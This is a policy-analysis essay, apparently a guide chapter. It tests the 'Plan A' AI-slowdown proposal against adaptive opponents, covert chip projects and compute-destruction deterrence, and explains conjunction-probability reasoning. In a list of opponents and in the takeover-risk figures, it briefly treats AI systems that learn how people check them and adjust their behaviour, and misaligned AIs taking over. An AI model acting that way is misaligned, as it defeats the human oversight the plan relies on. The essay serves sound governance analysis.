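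Money can speed up some steps in making hardware and other physical products, but not others. American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Manufacturers had years of earlier research to build on, and money let them start making doses before the trials ended. But researchers still had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease to see whether the vaccine worked. A government could similarly pay factories to start making monitoring devices before the red teams finish testing them, but it would risk having to replace them all if a red team found a serious flaw.

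Trust in measurements is harder to rush. In March 2020, the Food and Drug Administration let companies sell antibody tests without its prior authorisation. By May, it had tightened the rules because too many of the tests were unreliable. A flawed AI monitoring device could do more damage, because a false alarm might lead one government to accuse the other of cheating.

For Plan A, a crisis would probably help most with orders and spending. A president could quickly order companies to stop large training runs, and Congress could quickly fund inspectors. The declarations have a modest precedent in President Biden's October 2023 order, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on the most powerful AI models and largest computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, so a fast order may also be easy to undo. Recruiting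 people who understand AI hardware would take longer, because few exist and companies also want to hire them.

### Which deadlines can move

A late step does serious harm only if something else can't be postponed to match. If the bakers open three weeks late, they lose three weeks' sales, but they may lose the bakery if their loan offer expires before the landlord signs the lease. So the last check is what would happen during each delay.

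Many of Plan A's deadlines can move once companies have stopped training new models. In the scenario, research restarts in January 2030, after the participating governments quickly become confident that nobody can steal the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The AI Futures Project says that the plan doesn't depend on this date, because the governments could stay paused until they were confident. It does think the plan depends somewhat on the governments eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. A longer pause would help if the experts needed more time, but not if they never agreed.

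Waiting would also be expensive. Hamamoto reports that the data centres under construction in the scenario's 2028 cost twice the American military budget. Their owners would want to use them, so pressure on the president to restart would grow each month the monitoring devices were late.

The pause itself can't start late. With superintelligence due in 2030, the scenario's new president has only a year or so to stop the race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 is rather late by his own estimate. According to Hamamoto, he told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. If he is right, the runaway research that Plan A is meant to prevent is as likely as not to start before the new president takes office. That is a strong reason to begin with domestic rules, as he now favours, because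 the current government could adopt them without waiting for China or the next election.

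## Adding opponents who adapt

Early domestic rules would save time, but they would also give the companies they restrict longer to find ways round them. A timetable leaves this out because it treats everything in the plan's way as a fixed obstacle, even opponents who learn about the plan and respond to it. For the two bakers, a twelve-week wait for an oven is a fixed obstacle, but the café across the street is an opponent. If the bakers put a poster in their window, the café's owner may read it and start selling half-price breakfasts on 1 September.

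Past records predict obstacles better than they predict opponents. If one oven in ten arrived late last year, about one in ten will probably be late this year. But the café's owner chooses when to cut his prices, and he will choose the week that hurts the bakers most.

Something similar seems to have happened with American export controls, which were designed to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of Chinese laboratories. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) cites an American official who said that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model on such chips anyway and has a data centre full of them in Inner Mongolia. The government wasn't sure how DeepSeek had obtained them. Fortune also describes Chinese laboratories secretly training their models on the outputs of American ones, which lets them copy some of the results without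 smuggling chips. A planner who counted only legal chip sales would have missed both the smugg
led chips and the copying.

A pathway for advanced AI should face at least these opponents:

- a party that signs the deal and cheats
- a state outside the deal, which can offer a home to companies that dislike the rules
- firms and lobbies that weaken the rules, before or after they become law
- officials who keep the powers the plan gives them and drop its safeguards
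- AI systems whose aims differ from their developers', because a capable system could learn how people check it and adjust its behaviour

### Moves and replies

For each safeguard in the plan, the planner answers four questions:

1. Who gains if the safeguard fails?
2. What is their best reply to it?
3. What would that reply cost them in money, time or risk of discovery?
4. What is the planner's next move?

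The next move is often another safeguard, so she asks the same questions about it. She can stop when further replies no longer change the result, either because the opponent's best remaining reply isn't worth making or because the opponent has a worthwhile reply to everything she can do. In the second case, the safeguard doesn't work, and the plan has to succeed without it.

Suppose the bakers plan to attract customers with cheap loaves in September (all figures here are invented). If this worked, the café would lose 2,000 in profit, so it will spend 600 to match their price for a month. The bakers then decide to supply restaurants instead. To do the same, the café would have to buy a bread oven for 15,000, which is more than the restaurant trade is worth to it, so the bakers don't need to plan for another response from the café.

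Asking about cost also restrains critics. Otherwise, someone who dislikes a plan could imagine opponents with unlimited money and perfect foresight, and no plan would survive them.

The table applies the questions to four safeguards in Plan A. The entries are mostly guesses at what a sensible opponent would do.

| Safeguard | Who gains if it fails | Best reply | Cost of the reply | Planner's next move |
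|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments account for all AI chips | A government that wants a secret lead | Hide chips before the deal starts | Little compute; a crisis if the other side finds out | Keep the open projects ahead |
| Members control the supply of new chips | A state outside the deal | Buy smuggled chips and host foreign companies | High prices; pressure from both superpowers | Offer it data centres and a share of the income |
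| Companies publish their research | A leading company | Choose research that is useful only with its own data or hardware | A narrower choice of projects | Have regulators restrict the research directly |
| Nobody stores some customers' conversations | Officials who want to watch people | Keep the monitoring and drop the privacy rule | Public anger, if the public learns of it | Let a court or legislature check them |

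A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post suggested how the company might reply. One author answered that the team wants publication to discourage research on algorithms, because it would rather have progress come from compute. But another commenter reports that Romeo Dean, one of the six authors, has accepted that the essential part of slowing algorithmic progress must come from regulators, not from openness alone. That is a useful result of the procedure, because the plan then relies on a different safeguard, whose opponents the planner can examine next.

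### The covert project

Plan A deserves credit for closely examining one opponent, a government that signs the deal and builds AI in secret. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was one of the team's main concerns from the start. The team wrote a side story in which the Chinese Communist Party hides a project beneath a hydroelectric power station, and worked out how much electricity the project would need, how smuggled chips would get there and how fast its AI would improve.

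Making both governments afraid of AI wouldn't remove this opponent. A commenter on the launch post pointed out that frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling for AI capability, but each could still gain by secretly going above it. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating. That's true, but Plan A is meant to work between governments that don't trust each other to do so.

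The Plan A team expects to leave about 1.5 per cent of existing chips untracked, as Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A*. It has also estimated how much compute a single secret project could collect, in figures quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the team. The team estimates with 80 per cent confidence that, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments were competent, the project could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving America unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate equals about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

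One author says such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and gives it roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts by 2040 without being detected. But the post on further research says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Its author also warns that such projects would be much more worrying if the deal began deep into an intelligence explosion, because the cheaters would then start with better AI.

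### How long a 30-fold gap would last

A hidden project can improve without new chips, since better algorithms let it do more with the chips it has. Suppose it starts with 1/30 of the compute the leading laboratories had when the deal began, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *r* every year. The project will match what those laboratories could do at the start of the deal after *t* years, where *r*<sup>*t*</sup> = 30, so *t* = ln 30 / ln *r*.

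The table gives the answer for three invented rates. It also shows what happens if the starting gap is half or twice as large.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 15-fold gap | 30-fold gap | 60-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 2 times | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 1.3 times | 10.3 years | 13.0 years | 15.6 years |

If inspectors found half of the hidden chips, the gap would grow from 30-fold to 60-fold. With algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient each year, the fastest rate, that would gain the inspectors less than eight months. Slowing the improvement to 1.3 times a year would gain them about ten years. The speed at which algorithms improve therefore matters much more than whether inspectors would miss 1 per cent of the chips or 2 per cent.

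Alexander reports that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In this simple model, a 30-fold gap lasts a decade only if efficiency improves less than about 1.4-fold a year. The team's own model is more detailed, and a project that had caught up with the laboratories of 2029 would still have to build superintelligence. But a reader who expects much faster gains has reason to ask what else would hold the project back for so long.

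The cheating government's best reply is to raise the rate by copying the algorithms that Plan A would require companies to publish. Plan A therefore restricts new algorithms and lets the open projects improve mainly by adding chips, because, as one author explains in the discussion of further research, algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. Kokotajlo would also adjust the open projects' speed to keep them ahead of any hidden project without giving it too much to steal.

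He adds that anyone who thinks a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should be even more afraid of the present race, because the main laboratories have far more compute and might need only a few months. This is a good reply to someone who would rather race, but it doesn't make the deal any safer. Fast progress on a few chips would make both plans more dangerous.

### The "dry tinder" objection

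Letting the open projects add chips helps against a hidden project but gives an advantage to anyone who openly breaks the deal. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compares the new data centres to dry tinder. In his analogy, a city stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have without them.

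Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies this. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought cites the Plan A team's estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

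Those times may be too short. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some research has to wait for results, and more chips won't make a week-long experiment finish in a day. This is a strong objection to the one-day figure, but even an explosion that took a month would leave governments little time to respond.

Algorithms would add to the danger from chips. Companies would publish some that the Consortium then banned as too dangerous, so a government that broke the deal could start using them almost at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to try, and each might fear that another would go first, giving it a reason to move sooner.

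How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Forethought says that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. But if the chance is 10 per cent, partly because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the added compute could make things much worse. Kokotajlo thinks a collapse would leave the world no worse off than having no deal, because people would know more about alignment and would probably destroy the new data centres. According to Friedman, the authors put the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48 per cent, so a lot depends on whether governments would destroy them.

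### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's arrangement for destroying the data centres is called mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Mowshowitz calls Plan A's arrangement a version of this. Plan A goes further, because each government deliberately makes its new data centres easy for the other to destroy.

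The kill switches would shut down American chips unless they kept receiving codes from China, and Chinese chips unless they kept receiving codes from America. The sites in Mongolia and Canada are a backup in case someone got round the codes. Kokotajlo expects that if troops came to seize a data centre, its staff would wreck the chips first. He thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at buildings outside Washington.

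Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects the other to strike back. Forethought argues that the same logic works against Plan A. If America starts a forbidden project, China can stop it by destroying American data centres, but it then expects to lose its own in return. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages China from acting and doesn't discourage America from cheating.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing its data centres would do China 40 units of harm, that an American intelligence explosion might end in a disaster that would do it 100, and that destroying the chips would remove this danger. China should destroy the chips only if it thinks disaster is more than 40 per cent likely. A few years later, its economy might depend on AI so much that losing the data centres would do 70 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 70 per cent. Kokotajlo expects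 growing dependence to keep countries in the deal, but it would also make each less willing to punish the other for leaving.

The loss could be very large. Forethought thinks governments would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, because otherwise the country that broke the deal could quickly rebuild. By then, everything to be destroyed would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought expects companies to lobby hard against the destruction, and notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips.

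Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centres should have serious consequences, because otherwise governments might destroy one another's over a tariff. He wants them to do it only to prevent something worse, and to use ordinary diplomacy for everything else. He also accepts that a threat might fail. A future president could point to real progress on alignment and go ahead, while other governments decided that things would probably be fine. He thinks this would still be much better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and the other governments would have judged the risk acceptable.

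That is reasonable if they judge the risk correctly. But in the invented example, a government that saw a 35 per cent chance of disaster would also do nothing, and few people would call that risk bearable. The threat also wouldn't help if regulators everywhere approved the same dangerous system by mistake.

#### First strikes and false alarms

A government might use the weapon even if nobody had cheated. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China could destroy everyone's compute if its own economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. An unstable American president might do it for no good reason. Leaders who foresaw these risks would hesitate to sign.

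Forethought's figures weaken the example about China. In the scenario, America has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Each country keeps a reserve that the other can't destroy, with about as much compute as it had before the deal. If the two countries destroyed all of each other's compute outside these reserves, America would have roughly ten times as much as China, instead of less than twice as much. So China would fall further behind in AI by striking first, though it might gain in other industries. America would extend its lead in AI by striking first, which gives Chinese leaders their own reason to worry.

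The critic also objects that there is no clear alarm signal comparable to the radar that detects missiles. Kokotajlo relies on openness instead. Under Plan A, anyone could read records of the research as it happened, and rival companies would have a motive to expose anything suspicious. If auditors came once a month instead, a company could cheat as soon as they left, or persuade a few of them that dangerous work was harmless alignment research.

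Live records would help people notice a suspicious project sooner, but people might still disagree about what it meant. A government that planned to cheat would exploit that disagreement. Forethought adds that such a government could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, copy its models elsewhere before anyone destroyed the chips, and send troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests preventing AI systems everywhere from helping with such attacks, and banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres.

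More members would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, it would presumably have some data centres within America's reach and some within China's. America could then no longer stop Europe on its own, and China and Europe could cheat together. Kokotajlo also expects hard bargaining over who gets the power to destroy what, and thinks this could plausibly make the talks fail.

To prevent hesitation, Forethought raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make false alarms more dangerous. A government that wanted its rival's data centres destroyed could try to trigger a false alarm.

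#### Adding chips or improving algorithms

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, racers would first have to spend time building chips. Forethought would start this way because governments could later allow more chips if needed, but would be very reluctant to destroy a huge industry once they had built it.

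Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. But he points out that people can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger numbers of familiar ones. Spare compute could also help with safety. If the safest design needed ten times as many chips, a world still building chips could have enough within a year or two.

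The alternative also helps the covert project, because better algorithms would leak to it and close its 30-fold gap sooner. To limit this, Forethought suggests tighter security, and algorithms that work well only on very large or specialised systems. Neither side claims to know which approach is safer. A planner who mainly fears a hidden laboratory has reason to prefer adding chips, and one who mainly fears an open collapse, improving algorithms. Checking the plan against only one of these opponents would make the choice look easier than it is.

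### When the people in charge adapt

The governments that carry out a plan can also change it. Under Plan A, they would have physical access to nearly all the computers that run AI, at a time when people used AI for almost everything. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that this would make mass surveillance technically trivial. The plan promises that some conversations will not be stored, but the critic reports that this promise would fully cover computing power equal to only 100,000 H100 chips worldwide and partly cover another 100 million. The equivalent of up to 100 billion chips would have no such protection. The plan has elaborate measures to stop governments from leaving the deal, but the critic found few to make them respect privacy.

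A commenter on the critique turned this into a general argument. Any plan that limits everyone's power has an otherwise identical version in which the people carrying it out keep more power for themselves, and the commenter thinks they would always rationally choose that version. For example, why would China agree to Plan A when it could have Plan A without the privacy rules?

Kokotajlo accepts that America and China could begin Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but he says other plans have the same weakness, and that Plan A would still work with far more private use of AI. He told 80,000 Hours that publishing how companies train their models would help the public notice if a president had secretly made the models loyal to himself. When Rodriguez asked whether this would be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, Kokotajlo said it wouldn't. In one of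 his team's exercises, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

Some safeguards can last because one of the rivals carrying out the plan needs them. China needs to see American research to know that America isn't cheating, so it would resist if Washington tried to make that research secret again. But the privacy rules mainly protect ordinary people, who have no part in the negotiations, and both governments could drop them without harming each other. For each safeguard, a planner should therefore ask whether anyone with the power to defend it would lose if it disappeared.

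One defender of Plan A thinks some governments would have such a reason. European countries would want to use AI for state secrets without their neighbours reading them, and companies could sell the same protection to the public. The critic doubts that governments would extend this protection to foreigners.

The commenter who made the general argument concludes that only a complete shutdown of AI development can avoid concentrating power. But even a plan for a complete shutdown could tempt governments to close every laboratory except their own.

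For America, Kokotajlo suggests a law that lets the government regulate AI but has the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress oversee the president's decisions. This gives someone else the power to object. A president who wanted to escape this oversight could withhold information from the committee or fill it with allies, so the planner would have to ask the same four questions about the committee.

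## Putting probabilities on a path

A committee of Congress that oversees the president is one more thing that has to work, and every step that might fail lowers the chance that the whole pathway succeeds. To estimate that chance, a planner multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. For two steps A and B, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

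This is the conjunction rule, and it extends to any number of steps. If a pathway has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole pathway has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>). So a planner can be confident about every step and still have a plan that will probably fail.

The words "given A" matter. Suppose the two bakers have an 80 per cent chance of getting their loan. The landlord is 90 per cent likely to sign a lease if they have the loan and 15 per cent likely if they don't, which makes a lease 75 per cent likely overall. Their chance of getting both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Multiplying the two overall chances instead would give 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, which is too low because it ignores that the loan helps them get the lease.

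### Why added detail can make a story seem likelier

Adding an event to a story can't make the story more probable, because whenever the longer story comes true, the shorter one does too. But people often judge the longer story to be more likely, a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

One of their experiments resembles the task of judging a scenario. In July 1982, they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and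 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though its scenario required an invasion as well as a suspension.

The invasion probably made the suspension seem more likely because it supplied a reason for it. Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. A reader of a scenario also sees only one version, and "An AI escapes from a data centre in 2028, voters panic, and the new president signs a deal with China" can seem more likely than "the United States and China sign a deal in 2029".

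People make the mistake even when they see both versions. In the best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Asked which was more probable, 85 per cent chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the option to rule this out, 57 per cent of another group still got it wrong.

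Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. They asked people what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was instead how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25 per cent did. A reader of Plan A can use the same method by imagining 100 versions of the next ten years and counting those with any US-China deal before counting those with a deal like the one in the scenario.

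### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make a plan look far less likely to succeed than it is. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, such as surviving closer scrutiny and collecting enough delegates. He gave Trump about an even chance at each, which comes to roughly 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination the following year.

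The method behind the 2 per cent forecast was faulty, though one surprise doesn't prove the forecast wrong. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who use the method tend not to raise their estimates enough as they imagine each stage going well, to be reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, and to overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome.

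The number of stages also affects the overall probability when it shouldn't. If a step has a 90 per cent chance of success and a critic splits it into three, each part needs a chance of nearly 97 per cent to keep the overall chance the same. A critic who gives each part 80 per cent, which sounds generous, has cut the step's chance to 51 per cent without finding anything wrong with it.

Suppose a plan has five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance overall. If the steps are independent, the plan has a 3 per cent chance. But suppose that a crisis would make every step easier. The crisis has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and with it each step has a 90 per cent chance. Without it, each has a chance of about 33 per cent, so the overall figure for each step is still 50 per cent:

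0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.33 ≈ 0.5

The chance that all five steps happen is now

0.3 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.7 × 0.33<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.18

The plan is nearly six times as likely as the simple multiplication suggested, although no step on its own has become more likely. The reason is that each success is evidence that the crisis has come. Once the first step has happened, the chance that there has been a crisis rises from 30 to 54 per cent, which improves the odds of the second step, and so on:

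| Step | Chance overall | Chance once the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 64% |
| Third | 50% | 76% |
| Fourth | 50% | 84% |
| Fifth | 50% | 88% |
| All five | 3% if multiplied | 18% if multiplied |

The American unemployment benefits of 2020 are a real example of how one event can make several others likely. One commentator compared early opinions of Plan A to opinions in January 2020 about whether Trump would approve those benefits. Mowshowitz replies that people should have been able to predict them, because something similar was likely to follow once lockdowns had lasted for months. He admits that he didn't predict them. But the example comes from a year in which the crisis did happen, so it doesn't show how often crises happen or how often governments respond to them well.

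Plan A's odds depend heavily on such links. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a major deal with China, making companies go much slower than full speed, and total research transparency each seem unlikely, with transparency probably the least likely. If each had a 20 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.8 per cent. The odds given for the plan are several times higher, which makes sense only if a government frightened enough to do one of these things would probably do the others.

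A planner who relies on a crisis also has to defend the probability they give it. In the example, lowering the chance of a crisis from 30 to 10 per cent, with the other figures unchanged, cuts the whole plan's chance from 18 to about 6 per cent. The crisis also has to help with every step. A war over Taiwan might frighten voters and make Congress act quickly, but also end any hope of agreement with China. If the chance of a crisis were still 30 per cent, and it raised four steps to 90 per cent but cut the fifth to 20 per cent, the plan's chance would be about 4 per cent, hardly better than if the steps were independent.

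### Other routes to the same outcome

The conjunction rule gives the probability of one route, but other routes may also reach the goal. Suppose there are three routes to a verified slowdown, each with an 8 per cent chance of success. Governments might start with a summit, start with domestic rules and extend them to China, or agree to limit chips but not algorithms. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.92<sup>3</sup>, or about 22 per cent.

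The three routes probably aren't independent, because they all need a willing American president. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of one, and each route then has an independent 40 per cent chance of working. Each route has an 8 per cent chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>), or about 16 per cent. Adding more routes that need a willing president could never raise that chance above 20 per cent.

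Plan A has many close variants. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one participant counted about five plans that compete with the scenario's version, including one that limits chips more than algorithms. An estimate of the odds of a good outcome has to include these plans too.

The exact scenario, with its dates and citizens' dividends, has almost no chance of coming true, but that isn't a fair objection. Mowshowitz points out that every future, including the one that happens, contains unlikely events. A useful estimate therefore gives the probability of a class of futures, and the planner has to say which futures belong to it.

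### The authors' own figures

Plan A gives several probabilities for the plan it proposes. People often repeat these numbers without their assumptions, which makes the numbers seem to conflict more than they do.

| Figure | Source | What might happen | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–15% | Five authors' separate guesses, reported by Hamamoto and Friedman | Governments carry out Plan A | Nothing |
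| 5–20% | Kokotajlo, from memory | Governments carry out Plan A "or something like it" | Nothing |
| About 48% | The authors' analysis, reported by Friedman | The deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years | The deal exists |
| About 15% | Kokotajlo, from memory | "Total catastrophe" | Governments carry out Plan A |
| 19–30% | The authors' separate guesses, reported by Hamamoto | Misaligned AIs take over | Governments try Plan A |
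| 42% | Lifland, reported by Hamamoto | A great future | Governments try Plan A from early 2029 |

The first two ranges probably describe the same guesses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors had put some quick numbers in a supplement, which he recalled as "something like 5% and 20%". Hamamoto, who reread the supplements in October 2026, gives 3 to 15 per cent, as does Friedman. Kokotajlo may have misremembered or been thinking of a slightly broader set of plans, so 3 to 15 per cent is the safer range to quote. It shows how far the authors disagree, not the margin of error around a measured value, and the truth could easily lie outside it.

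The 48 per cent risk applies only after the governments have made a deal. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.3 per cent a year, because 0.937<sup>10</sup> is about 0.52. The deal would then have a 72 per cent chance of staying intact for five years and a 27 per cent chance of staying intact for twenty. But the risk probably isn't constant. New American presidential terms begin in 2033 and 2037, and if all the risk came at those two moments, it would be about 28 per cent each time. Kokotajlo expects the deal to get harder to leave over time, which would put more of the risk in the early years.

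Past agreements are little help in checking this figure. *Introducing Plan A* mentions the START nuclear treaties, which lasted for decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. At a failure rate of 6.3 per cent a year, half of such deals would fail within about eleven years, which lies between the two examples. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within a few years or decades. At the same failure rate, a pause would have a 14 per cent chance of lasting thirty years.

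Kokotajlo's 15 per cent is harder to reconcile with the others. He compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and one bullet in six chambers gives a risk of about 17 per cent. But the authors' written guesses put the chance of misaligned AIs taking over at between 19 and 30 per cent. By "total catastrophe" he may have meant something worse than a takeover, such as human extinction, or he may have been picturing a well-executed version of the plan. He also said that different people had different answers. In an earlier set of plans, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at only 7 per cent under strong international cooperation with ten years of heavy investment in safety, so estimates depend heavily on how good they assume the cooperation will be.

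One author, Lifland, estimates a 42 per cent chance of a great future if governments try the plan. Hamamoto originally reported this as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, and later corrected it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that governments try the plan, the chance that they try it and get a great future is 0.1 × 0.42, or about 4 per cent. Multiplying the 42 per cent by the 52 per cent chance that the deal stays intact would be a mistake, because Lifland assumes only that governments attempt the plan, so his estimate should already allow for deals that fail.

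Kokotajlo gave both kinds of estimate in his interview. He said people would probably solve alignment with enough time, if they do Plan A really well. All things considered, he thought people won't solve these problems in time. The answers are consistent because he doesn't expect people to do Plan A really well.

Lifland gives a 28 per cent chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan D, in which companies race at nearly full speed. If a failed deal left the world in as much danger as Plan D, failed deals alone would produce a takeover risk of 0.48 × 0.75, or 36 per cent, which is more than his 28 per cent for the whole of Plan A. So unless the 48 per cent estimate and Lifland's figures come from people who disagree, either a failed deal leaves the world much safer than a race would have, or many of the impaired deals keep working. The argument about the compute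 that would have built up before a collapse therefore affects the odds of the whole plan.

### When an unlikely plan deserves effort

To decide whether to work on a plan with a 5 per cent chance of success, a planner also needs to know how much her work would change the probability of each result and how good or bad each result would be. She multiplies each change in probability by the value of that result, then adds up the products.

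Suppose a group is considering a campaign for an international slowdown. Carrying on as usual is worth 0 and the full plan is worth 100.

| Result | Chance without the campaign | Chance with it | Value | Effect of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 5% | 6% | 100 | +1.0 |
| Partial version | 20% | 25% | 20 | +1.0 |
| Deal that collapses halfway | 4% | 7% | −50 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | | +0.5 |

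The campaign is worth running even though the full plan remains very unlikely. But half of the benefit comes from the partial version. Without that version, or if a halfway collapse did 70 units of harm instead of 50, the campaign would do more harm than good. Even a total of +0.5 may not be enough, because the same people might achieve +1 by working on something else, such as a domestic law.

Lifland's estimates give a rough idea of how much more a full slowdown might help than a smaller improvement. He puts the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover at 25 per cent under Plan D, 40 per cent if the leading laboratory merely uses some of its lead for safety, and 72 per cent under Plan A. Making Plan A one percentage point more likely, and Plan D one point less likely, therefore raises the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 percentage points. The same shift from Plan D to the more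 modest plan raises it by 0.15 points. By this measure, someone should prefer to work on Plan A if she can change its odds at least a third as much as those of the modest plan. Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the racing plans.

#### Partial success and halfway failure

Greenblatt argues for pushing an unlikely plan largely because partial success would still be valuable. He thinks that similar proposals would also be good, that badly executed versions could develop into better ones, and that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest. Kokotajlo agrees about one important part, research transparency. He told 80,000 Hours that if total transparency proved impossible, he would be very happy with several independent auditors who could check companies' answers against the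 underlying records. Some of his co-authors thought from the start that more ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

Some partial versions don't help, however. The Plan A exercises in which players limited compute without opening up research ended badly, so Greenblatt's claim is more convincing for versions that keep the transparency than for those that keep only the limits. A planner can test the claim by removing one part of the plan at a time and asking whether the rest is better than doing nothing.

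A failed attempt can also be useful, as with the evidence for a shutdown that Soares thinks Plan A might produce. The bakers could learn from a failed loan application that the shop would never have made money. But if they signed a lease and then lost the loan, they would owe rent on a shop they couldn't open. A good plan puts the steps people can learn from before the steps that are hard to reverse.

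Hobbhahn at first thought Plan A needed too many unlikely steps, but came to think it was the best plan available. He may be right, though the best available plan can still have fixable weaknesses. Another reader, Tyler John, had the same first reaction and still wants more nimble plans while he works on verification technology. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, says a good plan avoids relying on too many specific pieces of luck. He thinks Plan A has some, but not unlimited, room to recover from failures.

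#### Comfortable improbabilities

A commenter on the launch post argued that people should put most of their energy into preparing for the unlikely futures in which humanity gets lucky. The commenter called this "playing to our outs". In card games, an out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. A player who can win only with a queen should play as if the next card will be a queen.

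Yudkowsky's 2022 post *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* warns against taking this too far by planning on comfortable improbabilities. Someone reasons that everything is lost unless a certain hopeful assumption is true, so she may as well assume it. This can be reasonable once, but people tend to do it again whenever they reach another obstacle. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20 per cent chance of being true, she is planning for 0.8 per cent of possible futures and may stop noticing chances to help in the rest.

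The card player knows how many queens are in the pack, but the planner usually doesn't know how many ways there are to win. She should therefore list the assumptions she made because the plan would be hopeless without them, and estimate the chance that all of them are true. Then she can ask what her work would achieve if one were false. Tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and hiring AI experts into government would help with domestic regulation even if China never signed anything. Working out which American data centres to build in Mongolia would be useful only if a deal was close. Someone who thinks Plan A has a 5 per cent chance can still have good reason to start on the first three now and leave the Mongolia work until a deal looks much more likely.

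## Comparing the paths that rival advocates draw

A planner can also start from a step she likes. Suppose one of the two bakers has always wanted a wood-fired oven. When electricity gets more expensive, she says wood will save them money, and when it gets cheaper, she says they can now afford the oven. She wants three written quotes before she will discuss an electric oven, but has none for the wood-fired one. When her partner shows that an electric oven would bake enough bread to pay the rent, she replies that a real bakery bakes over a fire.

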